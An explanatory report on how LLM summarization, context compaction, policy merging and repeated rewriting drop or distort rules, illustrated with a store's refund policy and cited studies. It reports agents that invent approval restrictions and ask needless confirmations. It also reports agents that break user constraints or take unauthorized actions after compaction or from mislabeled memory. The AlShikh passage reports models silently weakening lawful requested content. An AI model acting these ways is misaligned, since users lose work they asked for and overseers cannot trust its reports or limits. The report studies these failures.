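GLM's good results in the main experiment came largely from its summaries. It broke the rules about half the time when it continued from a summary by either of the other models. The agent matters too, since the first row shows that Claude broke the rules much less often than DeepSeek did when both used DeepSeek's summaries. Chen concludes instead that the summarizer determines the result, not the agent. Because the summarizer does affect the result, a company that switches to a cheaper model for summaries should retest its agent, even if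 the agent hasn't changed.

### Storing rules apart from the summary

The simplest remedy is to tell the summarizer to keep the rules. Wang and colleagues did this by adding a sentence to the Anthropic prompt that asked for every lasting constraint to be preserved, along with its conditions and details. On the chat histories, retention rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3 30B. These are large improvements, but both models still lost most of the constraints.

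A second method, which keeps the constraints out of the summarizing process, worked much better. A small model, Qwen3.5 9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting instruction to a separate list, along with the words that support it. After compaction, the software attaches the whole list to the summary.

| Histories | Retention, summary alone | Retention, separate list | Compliance, summary alone | Compliance, with list |
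|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The extra reading took less than 13 seconds even for chats with hundreds of messages. This reading is easier than summarizing because the model answers one question about one message at a time.

The method covers only the user's messages, so it would still miss a refund policy that the agent had opened as a file. It also adds instructions to the list without removing any. If Yue had later approved the deletions, "don't act until I tell you to" would have stayed on the list, and the agent would have had to work out that it no longer applied. Each entry is also a new one-sentence version of the instruction, so it could lose an exception, as any rewrite could.

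Chen tested a method in which the software keeps the exact text of each rule outside the material it summarizes and reinserts that text after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. The agents still completed permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague or spending less than the limit, in 99% of 84 tests.

Verbatim copying works only for rules that the software can identify and quote, so it can't preserve a preference that someone implied over several messages. An agent may also break a rule it can see, particularly if the rest of the summary conflicts with it, as the 13 sessions with deletions in the inbox experiment show.

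In Chen's tests, compaction did not increase violations when three models received the company policies in the system prompt, because the software supplies that prompt in full each time. Compaction increased violations by 50 points when the same policies came from the user, 45 when they came from the agent's long-term memory and 33 when they came from a tool. A store that wants its refund rules to last should therefore put them in the system prompt or insert them again after each compaction.

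### Rules that the agent invents

Compaction can also add rules. Chu found unsupported restrictions in 1.2% of summaries for Qwen3 8B and 2.4% for gpt-oss-20b. These rates are not directly comparable with those in ConPACT, where more than four fifths of constraints disappeared, because Wang and colleagues counted known constraints that were missing, while Chu counted summaries that contained something extra. Chu also put the rules in the system prompt, where compaction could not remove them.

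Larger models invented restrictions at similar or lower rates: 1.3% for gpt-oss-120b, 1.7% for Qwen3 235B and 0.3% for Kimi K2.6. Chu also cites an OpenAI report that a model in training once followed restrictions it had made up in an earlier summary.

Chu used same-snapshot replay to test whether an invented restriction changes what the agent does next. This method restores the task to its exact state at the moment of compaction, then runs the agent from there several times with different versions of the summary. One version replaces the invented restriction with neutral filler. Another replaces a different sentence with filler, to check whether any edit would have the same effect. A third corrects the restriction to state what the agent is actually allowed to do. If the agent behaves differently between versions, the edit is the likely cause, although runs also vary at random.

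The table shows how many runs included at least one request for confirmation.

| Set of tasks | Original summary | Restriction replaced with filler | Restriction corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development tasks | 251 of 256 | 151 of 256 | 6 of 256 |
| New tasks, main test | 126 of 148 | 119 of 148 | 43 of 148 |
| New tasks, follow-up | 121 of 156 | 106 of 156 | 27 of 156 |
| New tasks, later check | 118 of 136 | 107 of 136 | 46 of 136 |

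On the development tasks, which Chu used to build the method, removing the restriction made a large difference. In a test on new tasks that Chu specified in advance, the difference nearly vanished (p = 0.58, so chance could easily explain it). The follow-up reached p = 0.027, but Chu planned it after seeing the first result and does not count it as a replication. The later check, also specified in advance, was not significant either (p = 0.11).

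Correcting the restriction worked far better than removing it, probably because of how the restrictions arose. On the new tasks, most of them appeared after the system rejected a request. In one case, an agent asked the system to publish to "release notes for version 4.2", which was the wrong destination, and the system refused. The summary then included an invented rule that publishing the release notes needed explicit approval, although the agent could have published to the correct destination without asking. Deleting the rule didn't stop the next agent from asking, because the summary also omitted the name of the correct destination. Only restoring that name solved the problem.

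False approvals were rarer but more dangerous. Across two sets of replays, replacing them with filler reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs. Chu decided to combine the sets only after seeing the results, and all the improvement came from gpt-oss-20b. Agents given the full history instead of a summary took no unauthorized actions in the same tasks.

Many of the invented restrictions on the development tasks seem to have started before the summary. In 46 of 64 cases, the agent's earlier reasoning had connected the action with approval, often as a guess. The system prompt contained the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. Unsupported restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% of summaries on the development tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new ones. Agents still asked for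 the approvals they needed about as often as before.

The new sentence is safe only if the rules and the request include every approval requirement the agent must follow, as they did in Chu's tasks. The store's rules don't, because Rule 1 exempts some refunds from approval but neither rule requires approval for the rest. An agent with Chu's sentence in its system prompt could reasonably conclude that it may refund a $900 order without asking anyone.

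## Merging rules from several sources

The store might want to replace its handbook, a lawyer's memo on EU returns and a year of emails from the managers with a single refund policy. Merging these texts can cause omissions, as summarizing can. It can also cause conflation, as when the merged refund sentence applied Rule 1's $100 cap to Rule 2.

### What a merge should preserve

A request to "merge these policies" could mean keeping every rule, keeping only what the sources share, or finding a compromise. The table applies each meaning to Rules 1 and 2.

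| Aim | Merged refund policy |
|---|---|
| Keep every rule | Agents must refund any order an EU customer returns within 14 days. They may refund any other order without approval if it cost at most $100 and was delivered within 30 days, unless it was final sale. |
| Keep what both rules allow | Agents may refund an order without approval if an EU customer returned it within 14 days, it cost at most $100 and was delivered within 30 days, and it was not final sale. |
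| Compromise | Agents must refund any order up to $100 that a customer returns within 21 days. |

The policy that keeps every rule gives agents the right answer for each order, but it no longer shows that its first sentence comes from EU law. A manager who later wants to cap all refunds at $100 might not realize that the store can't change that sentence.

The policy that keeps only the shared content covers very few orders. It describes the refunds that both rules allow, but an agent who used it as the whole policy would refuse to refund the EU customer's $250 coat. The compromise might suit the managers if they chose to adopt it, but as a rewrite it is an invention, because 21 days appears in neither source. It also leaves out the coat.

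A prompt with only the instruction "merge" leaves the choice among these aims to the model, and readers of the result may not know which one it chose.

### Common refinement

In *Merging Partial Behavioural Models*, Uchitel and Chechik define precisely what it means to keep every rule. They use diagrams of a system's states and the actions possible in each state. An action can be required (the system must make it available), forbidden, or a "maybe" (the designers have not decided yet).

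One diagram *refines* another if it keeps all of the other's requirements and prohibitions. It may turn the other's maybes into requirements or prohibitions. A merge of two diagrams is a *common refinement*, a diagram that refines both. If no common refinement exists, the diagrams are inconsistent.

Uchitel and Chechik's main example is a lock that controls access to shared data. In one diagram, at least two readers can hold the lock at once. In another, only one writer can hold it at a time, and never alongside a reader, but the number of readers is left open. A diagram that allows one writer or up to two readers refines both, but it also forbids a third reader, which neither source did. Uchitel and Chechik therefore look for a *minimal* common refinement, which settles no more than it has to. A more cautious merge would leave open whether a third reader is allowed.

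Two sources can have several minimal merges. Suppose one document says that customers might be able to claim refunds by phone or on the website, without promising either, and another says that customers must be able to claim refunds somehow. A merged diagram could satisfy both documents by guaranteeing either the phone line or the website, and neither document favors one over the other. The diagrams can't express "at least one of these". Uchitel and Chechik argue that the person building the diagram should take part in the merge in such cases. A language model could pick the phone line and write a fluent sentence that doesn't show a choice was made.

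The "may" in Rule 1 is different from a "maybe" in this theory, which a refinement can remove. If the store recorded Rule 1's permission as a maybe, a merge that banned all refunds without approval would still count as correct. To protect the permission, the store has to record it as behavior required of the system, as in the EARS version of Rule 1.

The store also has to decide how to treat cases a rule doesn't cover. If Rule 1 just doesn't cover the final-sale order that an EU customer returns on day ten, Rule 2 applies and the two rules have a common refinement. But if the store's default forbids refunds without approval unless Rule 1 allows them, the same refund is both required and forbidden, so the rules have no common refinement. Someone then has to rank the rules before anyone can merge them.

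### Merging sources that conflict

Konieczny and Pino Pérez studied what a merge should look like when the sources contradict each other. In *Merging Information Under Constraints* (2002), each source is a set of logical statements, and a separate set of statements, the integrity constraints, must hold in the result whatever the sources say. They propose nine postulates that a merging method should satisfy. Five of them say, roughly:

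- The result obeys the constraints.
- The result is consistent if the constraints are.
- If the sources and the constraints are all compatible, the result is everything they say, combined.
- The result depends on what the sources mean and not on how they word it.
- When two sources each obey the constraints, merging them does not favor one over the other.

The other four describe how results should change when groups of sources combine or when the constraints become stricter.

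The postulate about compatible sources requires a merge to keep two rules at full strength if both can hold. The postulate about equal treatment would give the wrong result for Rules 1 and 2, because EU law outranks the managers. Treating the law as a constraint and only the managers' rules as sources fixes this. The merge then keeps as much of the managers' policy as the law allows.

Methods that satisfy all nine postulates can still give different results. Suppose two of the store's branches require both a receipt and a photograph for every refund, while a third requires neither. A majority method selects the policy with the fewest total disagreements, so it requires both items. An arbitration method is designed to avoid leaving any branch very dissatisfied, so it would require exactly one of the two items, which differs from each branch's policy on a single point. No branch proposed that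 policy, so a rewriter who produced it would be inventing a rule.

Majority methods also count copies as votes. If someone pastes one branch's policy into a second document and the merge treats the copy as another source, that branch gets an extra vote. Repeated rules should count separately only if they come from separate decisions.

The theory deals with statements that are true or false, so permissions and duties need the same kind of translation as in temporal logic.

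### Summarizing what two policies share

*Benchmarking LLMs on the Semantic Overlap Summarization Task* (Salvador, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models summarize only the information that appears in both of two texts. The order of the texts should make no difference. The researchers used 137 pairs of news articles from an earlier dataset and created 135 pairs of passages from companies' privacy policies. Three people wrote reference summaries for each privacy policy pair.

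Even the human summaries can lose rules. In one pair, Amazon and the hat retailer Lids had nearly identical passages on data security. Both told customers to protect their passwords and to "sign off when finished using a shared computer". One reference summary copied almost all the shared text. Another left out passwords and shortened the instruction about shared computers to "Sign off recommended", which drops the condition and turns the instruction into advice. This summary still served as a correct answer in the benchmark.

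The reference summaries average 22 words, while each pair of passages averages 662 words in total. A model that kept every shared condition could therefore score worse than one that wrote a short, general sentence.

The output of the 15 models, all from 2023, did not match the references closely. The main measure compares sentences by meaning on a scale where 1 is best. With the most detailed prompt, the average score on the privacy policies was between 0.34 and 0.51, depending on which program calculated the similarity. This prompt scored slightly higher than a one-sentence instruction on that measure and slightly lower on measures of shared words, but none of these measures counts the conditions the models lost.

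People also need to know what "shared" means. When annotators first summarized the news articles, they disagreed about what counted as common information, and some wrote little or nothing. In the store's case, someone could reasonably say that Rules 1 and 2 share only the topic of refunds.

### Claims that lose their source

A merge can preserve a statement but lose the record of who made it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in AI agents with long-term memory, which turn past sessions into short notes. These notes combine what the user said, what the agent suggested and what its tools returned. If a tool returns a document claiming that the user lives in Seattle, the note might read "The user lives in Seattle", just as it would if the user had said so. But only the user's own statement should allow the agent to change the address on an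 account.

The AuthMem-Bench benchmark has 350 pairs of session histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim. In one, the user states it directly. In the other, it comes from a source that can't authorize the later action, such as an outside document or the agent's own suggestion, and the user never adopts it. Seven models wrote notes from these histories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from widely used memory systems. An LLM judge checked the notes.

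In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one note gave a claim more authority than its source had. The exception was GPT-5.5 with one set of instructions, and it avoided the error only because it dropped all 350 of the unauthorized claims. Across all combinations, the results for unauthorized claims were:

| What happened to the claim | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The notes omitted it | 74.0% |
| The notes kept it but lost the limits on its use | 17.8% |
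| The notes kept it with its limits | 8.2% |

About two thirds of the claims that the models kept lost their limits. The error rate alone can be misleading. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average error rate, 5.2%, but it kept only 11.2% of the unauthorized claims, and nearly half of those lost their limits. The models also dropped 38.5% of the claims that users had stated themselves, so they were not carefully filtering out unreliable sources.

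Zhan and colleagues then changed the instructions to see what would help.

| Instructions for writing notes | Unauthorized claims kept | Kept without their limits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep whatever seems useful and lasting | 25.3% | 21.6% |
| Also keep this marked claim | 83.5% | 55.8% |
| Also keep the claim's source, certainty and any endorsement | 82.5% | 9.9% |

Telling the models to keep a claim made the problem worse, because they kept more claims without their limits. Most of the errors disappeared when the models were also told to keep the claim's source. Du and colleagues saw a similar benefit in clinical notes when their prompt named the hedges to preserve. But one claim in ten still lost its limits, even though the instructions identified the exact passage.

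#### Storing a label with each claim

Zhan and colleagues next gave agents a note and a task that depended on it. The table shows how often the agents took an action the source did not authorize, and how often they completed the same action when the user had authorized it.

| What the agent received | Unauthorized actions | Authorized tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
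| The claim, with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim, with a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim, with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim, with both its source in words and a label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When the note contained only the claim, agents acted about equally often with or without authority, because they couldn't tell the difference from the note. The general warning made them more cautious about everything. Describing the source in words helped only a little, while an explicit label worked much better. Writing "according to a customer" in a merged policy therefore may not be enough for an agent to draw the right conclusion.

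In a complete system, a model assigned the labels by finding the message that best supported each note. Unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while completed authorized tasks hardly changed, from 139 of 350 to 140.

That second figure also shows that labels can't restore a missing claim. The system had kept the relevant claim in only 256 of the 350 authorized cases. Merging therefore needs a check for omissions as well as a record of sources.

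Under the benchmark's labels, users can authorize actions but tools cannot. The store would need finer distinctions, because its agents might use the same tool to open the official handbook and an email in which a customer insists that final-sale items are refundable. For such cases, Zhan and colleagues suggest separate labels for trusted and untrusted tools.

### Conditions spread across several sentences

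The parts of a single rule may also need merging. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory systems keep a condition attached to the behavior it limits. Each test includes several unrelated facts and describes a person, pet or fictional character who does something only under a certain condition. A later question asks whether the character would do it in a particular situation.

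In the easy version, one sentence states both the behavior and the condition. In the hard version, three sentences in different places give the behavior, the condition and the connection between them. A policy can be split up like the hard version. Page 2 might allow refunds, page 5 might define final-sale items, and page 9 might exclude those items from the refund rules.

All four memory systems in the study compressed the hard texts too much. One character, Thorne, starts building clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored notes recorded that Thorne builds automatons and that he keeps a chart of his motivation. Each note was reasonable by itself, but they omitted the threshold that connects the two. When the question put his motivation at 5, the model replied that he probably wouldn't start a full build but might tinker, although the correct answer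 was no.

Giving the systems a stronger model generally did not help. Garg and colleagues also tested a system that stores every conversation word for word and retrieves the ones most similar to the question. This system can't lose a condition by summarizing, and it did best on conditional facts. It did worst when an answer required several facts from separate conversations. An agent with a similar system might find Rule 1 when a customer asks about a $60 order but miss Rule 2 because it is stored elsewhere.

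The hard version may overstate how often systems lose strict conditions. Its texts had to avoid phrases such as "only if", so some of them state the connection loosely. One says that a character's habit of painting sailboats in teacups "usually" returns when he feels wistful, while the answer key says he paints them exactly when he feels wistful. A system that faithfully stored "usually" could lead the agent to answer "probably" and be marked wrong. Policies that use "unless" and "only if" should be easier to store correctly.

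### Combining skills for AI agents

Agents often get rules from different sources through *skills*, which are folders of instructions and scripts for a kind of work, such as editing spreadsheets. Different people write these skills, and an agent may load several for one task.

The simplest way to combine skills is to give the agent all of them unchanged. This preserves every instruction, but the agent has to resolve conflicts while it works. *SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects programming tasks. As the number of instructions in four artificial skills rose from 20 to 140, the success rate fell from 71% to 28%. With skills merged by the paper's method, it fell only from 83% to 71%.

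SkillFusion merges skills before the agent starts work:

1. **Extracting constraints.** A model splits each skill into single instructions. For each one, it records the type (format, behavior, tool, priority or style), when the instruction applies and where it came from.
2. **Choosing pairs to compare.** Software selects pairs of instructions from different skills if they have the same type and can apply in the same situation. It also reconsiders other pairs if their type or scope is uncertain, if one of them always applies or if their meanings are similar.
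3. **Classifying the pairs.** A model labels each pair as a hard conflict, a soft conflict, redundant or compatible. If its confidence is low, a second prompt asks it to reconsider.
4. **Resolving the conflicts.** When conflicting instructions belong to different situations, the merged skill says which one to follow in each. Otherwise, it gives one of them priority. For a soft conflict, such as concise code against extensive comments, a model writes a shared instruction and then checks it against both originals. For a redundant pair, it keeps the more specific version.
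5. **Shortening the result.** The system groups related instructions and checks that each new summary still covers the originals.

In one example, a spreadsheet skill recommends the openpyxl library for editing formulas, and another requires the agent to use only Python's standard library for auditing files. The two instructions look contradictory without their scopes, but a merged skill that keeps the scopes can apply the first to editing and the second to auditing.

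The researchers compared SkillFusion with a simpler method in which a model rewrites the skills as one text, criticizes the result and revises it. Each row below covers five public skills.

| Type of task | Instructions in the sources | Kept by rewriting and revising | Kept by SkillFusion | Gain in task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 160 | 143 | 147 | 4.8 points |
| Web browsing | 78 | 71 | 74 | 4.0 points |
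| Software repair | 108 | 100 | 103 | 3.8 points |

SkillFusion kept only 3 or 4 more instructions per set, so much of the gain in task success may come from handling conflicts better. It still lost 4 to 13 instructions from each set. Each method produced only one merged skill per set, so another run could give different counts.

Recording when an instruction applies was especially useful. Removing the step that puts these conditions into a standard form lowered success on a set of programming tasks from 79.9% to 76.8%, the largest drop from removing any one component. Removing the final shortening step raised success slightly, to 81.1%. If a longer policy is acceptable, it may therefore be better to resolve its conflicts without shortening it afterward.

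Checking every pair for conflicts preserved fewer source instructions than checking only the pairs SkillFusion selected. In a set of 300 pairs labeled by people, checking every pair found 55 of the 60 real conflicts, compared with 50 for SkillFusion's selection. But it also reported 24 false conflicts instead of 9, and each false conflict leads the system to rewrite instructions that had nothing wrong with them. In the programming test, the merged skill kept 72% of the source instructions with all pairs checked, compared with 90% with SkillFusion's selection.

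When two instructions conflict in the same situation, the method prompts the model to favor whichever gives more correct results in that field. This works for spreadsheets, where a test can show which approach succeeds, but it would be risky for a company policy. No such test can show that EU law outranks a store's final-sale exception, so the store has to supply the ranking.

### Rules that only look like duplicates

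Huang and colleagues also classified 30 failures of the simpler rewriting method. In 9 cases, the merged text left out the conditions under which an instruction applied. In 7, it replaced the original instructions with a vague compromise, and in 5 it left priority between instructions unresolved. In 4, the model changed an instruction's meaning while removing duplicates.

Removing duplicates seems like the safest part of a merge, since the content is supposed to appear twice. The danger is that two rules can share nearly all their words and differ in the one condition that matters:

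- "Agents must refund any order a customer returns within 14 days of delivery."
- "Agents must refund any order a customer returns within 14 days of purchase."

Suppose a customer buys a lamp on March 1, receives it on March 8 and returns it on March 20. The delivery rule requires a refund because 12 days have passed since the lamp arrived. The purchase rule doesn't, because 19 days have passed since the customer bought it. If orders always arrive after customers pay for them, the delivery rule covers every case that the purchase rule does, so deleting the purchase rule is harmless. Deleting the delivery rule would take away this customer's refund.

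Standard examples of duplicates can have the same problem. *PassionNet* (Saleem, Asim and Dengel, 2024) describes software that finds duplicate and conflicting requirements. Its example of duplicates is a requirement that a system be able to process payments and another that it support *online* payment transactions. If a rewriter kept only the second, nothing would require the system to process payments in a shop.

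Their example of a conflict pairs a requirement to process payments within 24 hours with one to process all payments instantly. A system that processes every payment instantly also meets the 24-hour limit, so the rules are consistent in Uchitel and Chechik's terms. A tool that labels them a conflict can still be useful, because the difference in strictness may reveal that two departments expect different things. But the label doesn't mean the store has to give up one of the rules.

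Similar wording is a good reason to compare two rules, but not enough reason to delete one. A better test for duplicates is to look for a case that only one of the rules covers. If the search finds none and the rules have the same force, they are duplicates. A solver can run this search once the rules are in logical form.

When one rule covers more cases than another, which one to keep depends on why both exist. Suppose one rule says "Agents may refund orders up to $100" and another says "Agents may refund orders up to $100 delivered within 30 days." If both are in force, the shorter one makes the longer one unnecessary. If the managers added the 30-day limit to replace the old rule, only the longer one is valid. SkillFusion favors the more specific version, which would be right in the second case but would remove a permission in the first. The wording is the same in both cases, so the rewriter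 needs dates or an answer from the managers.

Exact duplicates can also carry information. If the handbook repeats a right from EU law word for word, agents need to see the sentence only once, but the merged policy should list both sources. Otherwise, a manager might later remove the sentence, thinking it was only the store's own rule.

### Merging principles for AI models

*Collective Constitutional AI* describes how, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, had about 1,000 Americans help write a *constitution*, a list of principles for training a chatbot. Participants used the online platform Polis to propose statements and vote on one another's. The organizers kept statements with enough support across different groups of voters, removed duplicates, combined similar ideas and rewrote the results as instructions for choosing between two responses.

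Removing duplicates shortened the list and also changed how often training used each principle. The training method repeatedly draws a principle from the list and asks a model which response fits it better. A principle that appeared in five wordings would come up five times as often as one that appeared once, much like the copied branch policy in a majority merge. Deleting the extra copies prevents this, but the organizers must then decide which statements mean the same thing.

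Deciding whether to merge similar rules can be difficult. Two rules like "The AI should not give medical advice" and "The AI should not give medical advice without suggesting a doctor" (both invented examples) could easily be grouped together, but a response that gives advice and suggests a doctor breaks the first and follows the second.

The published evaluation compared a model trained on the public's constitution with one trained on Anthropic's own, on social bias and on abilities such as language understanding and math. These tests could show whether the public's constitution produced a usable model, but not whether the remaining principles covered each statement the organizers had deleted or combined.

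*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) automates a similar step. It starts from people's choices between pairs of responses and tries to recover principles that explain them. A language model proposes many candidate principles, and software groups those with similar meanings. The method then takes one principle from each group, tests how well it predicts the original choices and keeps the best performers. If the two medical principles fell into the same group, the method would test only one of them.

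The main measure of success is how often a model following the finished constitution makes the same choices as the people did. This detects some losses, because the model should match fewer choices if the constitution lacks an important principle. But if only a few of the choices involved medical advice, replacing one medical principle with the other would barely change the score.

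## Rewriting the same document many times

The store will have to update its merged refund policy whenever the managers change a limit or EU law changes. If a model rewrites the whole policy from the previous version each time, it may drop a condition in any update, and the next rewrite will then start from a version without that condition.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a policy has 20 conditions, and each rewrite independently keeps each condition with probability 0.98. The chance that one rewrite keeps all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. After five rewrites, the chance that all 20 remain is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, although on average about 18 would remain.

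| Chance of keeping each condition, per rewrite | Policy whole after 1 rewrite | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 13% | 0.03% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 67% |

For a 95% chance of keeping all 20 conditions through five rewrites, a model could lose only about one condition in 2,000 per rewrite.

These figures assume that losses are independent across conditions and across rewrites. Real losses often occur together, because a model that skips a paragraph loses every condition in it. In an extreme case, one rewrite in 50 might drop all 20 conditions while the others keep everything. Each condition would still survive a rewrite 98% of the time, but all 20 would survive five rewrites about 90% of the time instead of 13%, and in the remaining cases none would survive.

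### DELEGATE-52

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how errors build up over many edits. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and Python code. It uses only reversible edits, so the original document serves as the answer key. The test works as follows:

1. A model receives a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, some related documents that it doesn't need, and an instruction. For example, it might have to split a ledger into one file for each category of expense.
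2. In a new session, the model receives the result and the opposite instruction, such as merging the files back into one ledger in date order.
3. Software compares the restored document with the original.
4. The next edit starts from the restored document, including any errors.

Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions. Each document has only five to ten different edits, so some of them repeat.

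The *reconstruction score* is the similarity between the restored document and the original, where 100 means that no content changed. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each kind of document. The recipe program gives 40% of the weight to ingredients, 40% to steps and 20% to tips. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams does. General-purpose measures were much less sensitive. When the two documents were similar in length, GPT-5.4's scores as an LLM judge had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the programs' scores.

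The table shows seven of the 19 models, including the best three and the worst.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 30.3 | 11.4 | 10.0 |

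The best three models lost about 25 points on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 were nearly tied after one round trip but finished 16 points apart, so a short test can't show how a model will do over many rewrites.

Most models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a final score of 98 or more in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did worse on ordinary prose than on code and repetitive, structured records. Company policies are mostly prose, so the Python results are a poor guide to how well a model would preserve them.

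Scores were also lower for longer documents. In a smaller test on five kinds of document, GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 for those of about 10,000. Removing the unneeded documents from the main test raised GPT-5.4's score from 71.5 to 77.8.

#### A few large failures

Most of the damage came from a few bad round trips. Laban and colleagues defined a critical failure as a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip. These failures accounted for 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one in 38% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 55%. Better models had fewer critical failures, and had them later.

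Losses also slowed over time. If GPT-5.4 had kept losing content at the rate of its first round trip, it would have finished at about 56 instead of 71.5. The slowdown is partly due to repeated edits. In a test with one document from each of 50 fields, GPT-5.4 finished at 87.1 when it repeated the same edit ten times and at 66.9 when it cycled through different edits. Salle and colleagues saw a similar slowdown over repeated compactions.

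Even so, the losses didn't stop. When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4 fell to 58.7.

#### Deleted and altered content

Laban and colleagues separated deletion from alteration by counting items, such as the ingredients in a recipe, in 38 of the 52 fields. They treated any fall in the count as deletion and the rest of the lost score as alteration. For example, if a restored recipe had 18 of its 20 ingredients and scored 80 out of 100, deletion would account for 10 of the lost points and alteration for the other 10.

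Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method undercounts deletion when a model drops one item and invents another, because the total stays the same. But in a separate analysis that labeled individual failures, most were also alterations.

This makes the errors of stronger models harder to notice. A reader can see at a glance that a policy has shrunk from 20 rules to 14, but can easily miss that a policy with all 20 rules now says "$1,000" instead of "$100".

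#### Tools did not help

In the main test, the models had to write out the whole document after each edit. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, so that the models could change one passage without rewriting the rest. With the tools, final scores fell by about 6 points on average, and GPT-5.4's fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

The researchers offer two explanations. Models using tools had to process two to five times as much input, and they often wrote out files directly instead of editing them with code. GPT-5.4 used code for 45% of its edits and GPT-4.1 for only 10%. Many of the tasks also involved reorganizing the whole document, which is hard to do with small changes.

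### What the benchmark does and doesn't show

After the paper attracted wide discussion, Microsoft clarified the findings in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The post describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test for long series of edits with little human checking. It does not measure a model's overall ability, whether the model completed its task or whether users were satisfied. The tools in the study were simpler than those in commercial products, which can reduce errors by checking the output and using software designed for a particular field.

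The post maintains that strong models lost roughly 19% to 34% over 20 interactions, and that the loss for Python was below 1%. It gives no measurements of commercial products, so how much their safeguards help is still an open question.

Each score covers a whole round trip, so it can't show whether an error arose in the edit or in the reversal. An LLM judge found that models had carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six, which may make the reversal easier and the score too high. The test also excludes summaries because they can't be reversed. The results therefore apply more closely to reorganizing a policy or changing its format than to shortening it.

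The tested models date from March 2026 or earlier, and no DELEGATE-52 scores for later ones appear to be public. Newer models probably do better, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, and the tested versions were 16 months apart.

More recent evidence shows that models still make unannounced changes. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or an HR policy. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the requested content without saying so in 42.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7% and GPT-6.2 Sol in 12.4%. The 13 non-Claude models averaged 5.8%. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude changes, the model admitted in about three quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgment, and better editing skills would not prevent changes of this kind.

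AlShikh tested single drafts, so the rates don't show what happens over repeated rewriting. But if nobody notices a change in one draft, it becomes part of the source for the next rewrite.

### Changes that push in one direction

Random errors can sometimes cancel out. For example, a model might strengthen a rule in one rewrite and weaken it in the next. But errors that mostly go in the same direction accumulate.

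Belem and colleagues, who found that models tend to make claims sound more certain, also had models rewrite their own output repeatedly, and the texts became more certain with each round. In medical texts, a claim that had become more certain usually stayed that way, while one that had become less certain was more likely to reverse and end up more certain than the original. If models treated rules similarly, a "should" that became a "must" would rarely change back, but nobody appears to have tested this.

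The choice of measure also affects whether a loss is detected. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) describes five rounds of rephrasing medical notes. After each round, the researchers trained programs on the new notes for two tasks. The programs predicted whether a patient would return to the hospital about as well after five rounds as after one, but they became steadily less accurate at assigning diagnosis codes, which depends on small details. A store that tested its refund policy only with typical requests could likewise miss the gradual loss of the policy's exceptions.

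Searching for key words can miss losses too. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), AI agents pass information along a chain of up to six messages. A model then answers twelve factual questions using only the latest message. For three of the five message formats, with a weaker model in the chain, the share of correct answers was 3 to 5 percentage points lower than the share of facts whose exact wording survived. The researchers suggest the messages kept the words but mixed up how they related to one another. A refund policy could similarly keep "$100", "30 days" and "final sale" but attach them to the wrong rules.

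### Context collapse and separate items

Repeated rewriting can also destroy most of a document in one step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this *context collapse* in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They observed it in an agent that worked through AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, and kept notes on useful strategies. A model rewrote all the notes after each task.

| Point in the test | Length of the notes | Accuracy |
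|---|---|---|
| Without any notes | None | 63.7% |
| Step 60 | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
| Step 61 | 122 tokens | 57.1% |

The notes lost more than 99% of their length in one rewrite, and the agent then did worse than with no notes. This is a single case, so it shows that a collapse can happen but not how often. The accuracy figures understate the loss of content, since the full notes had raised accuracy by only 3 points.

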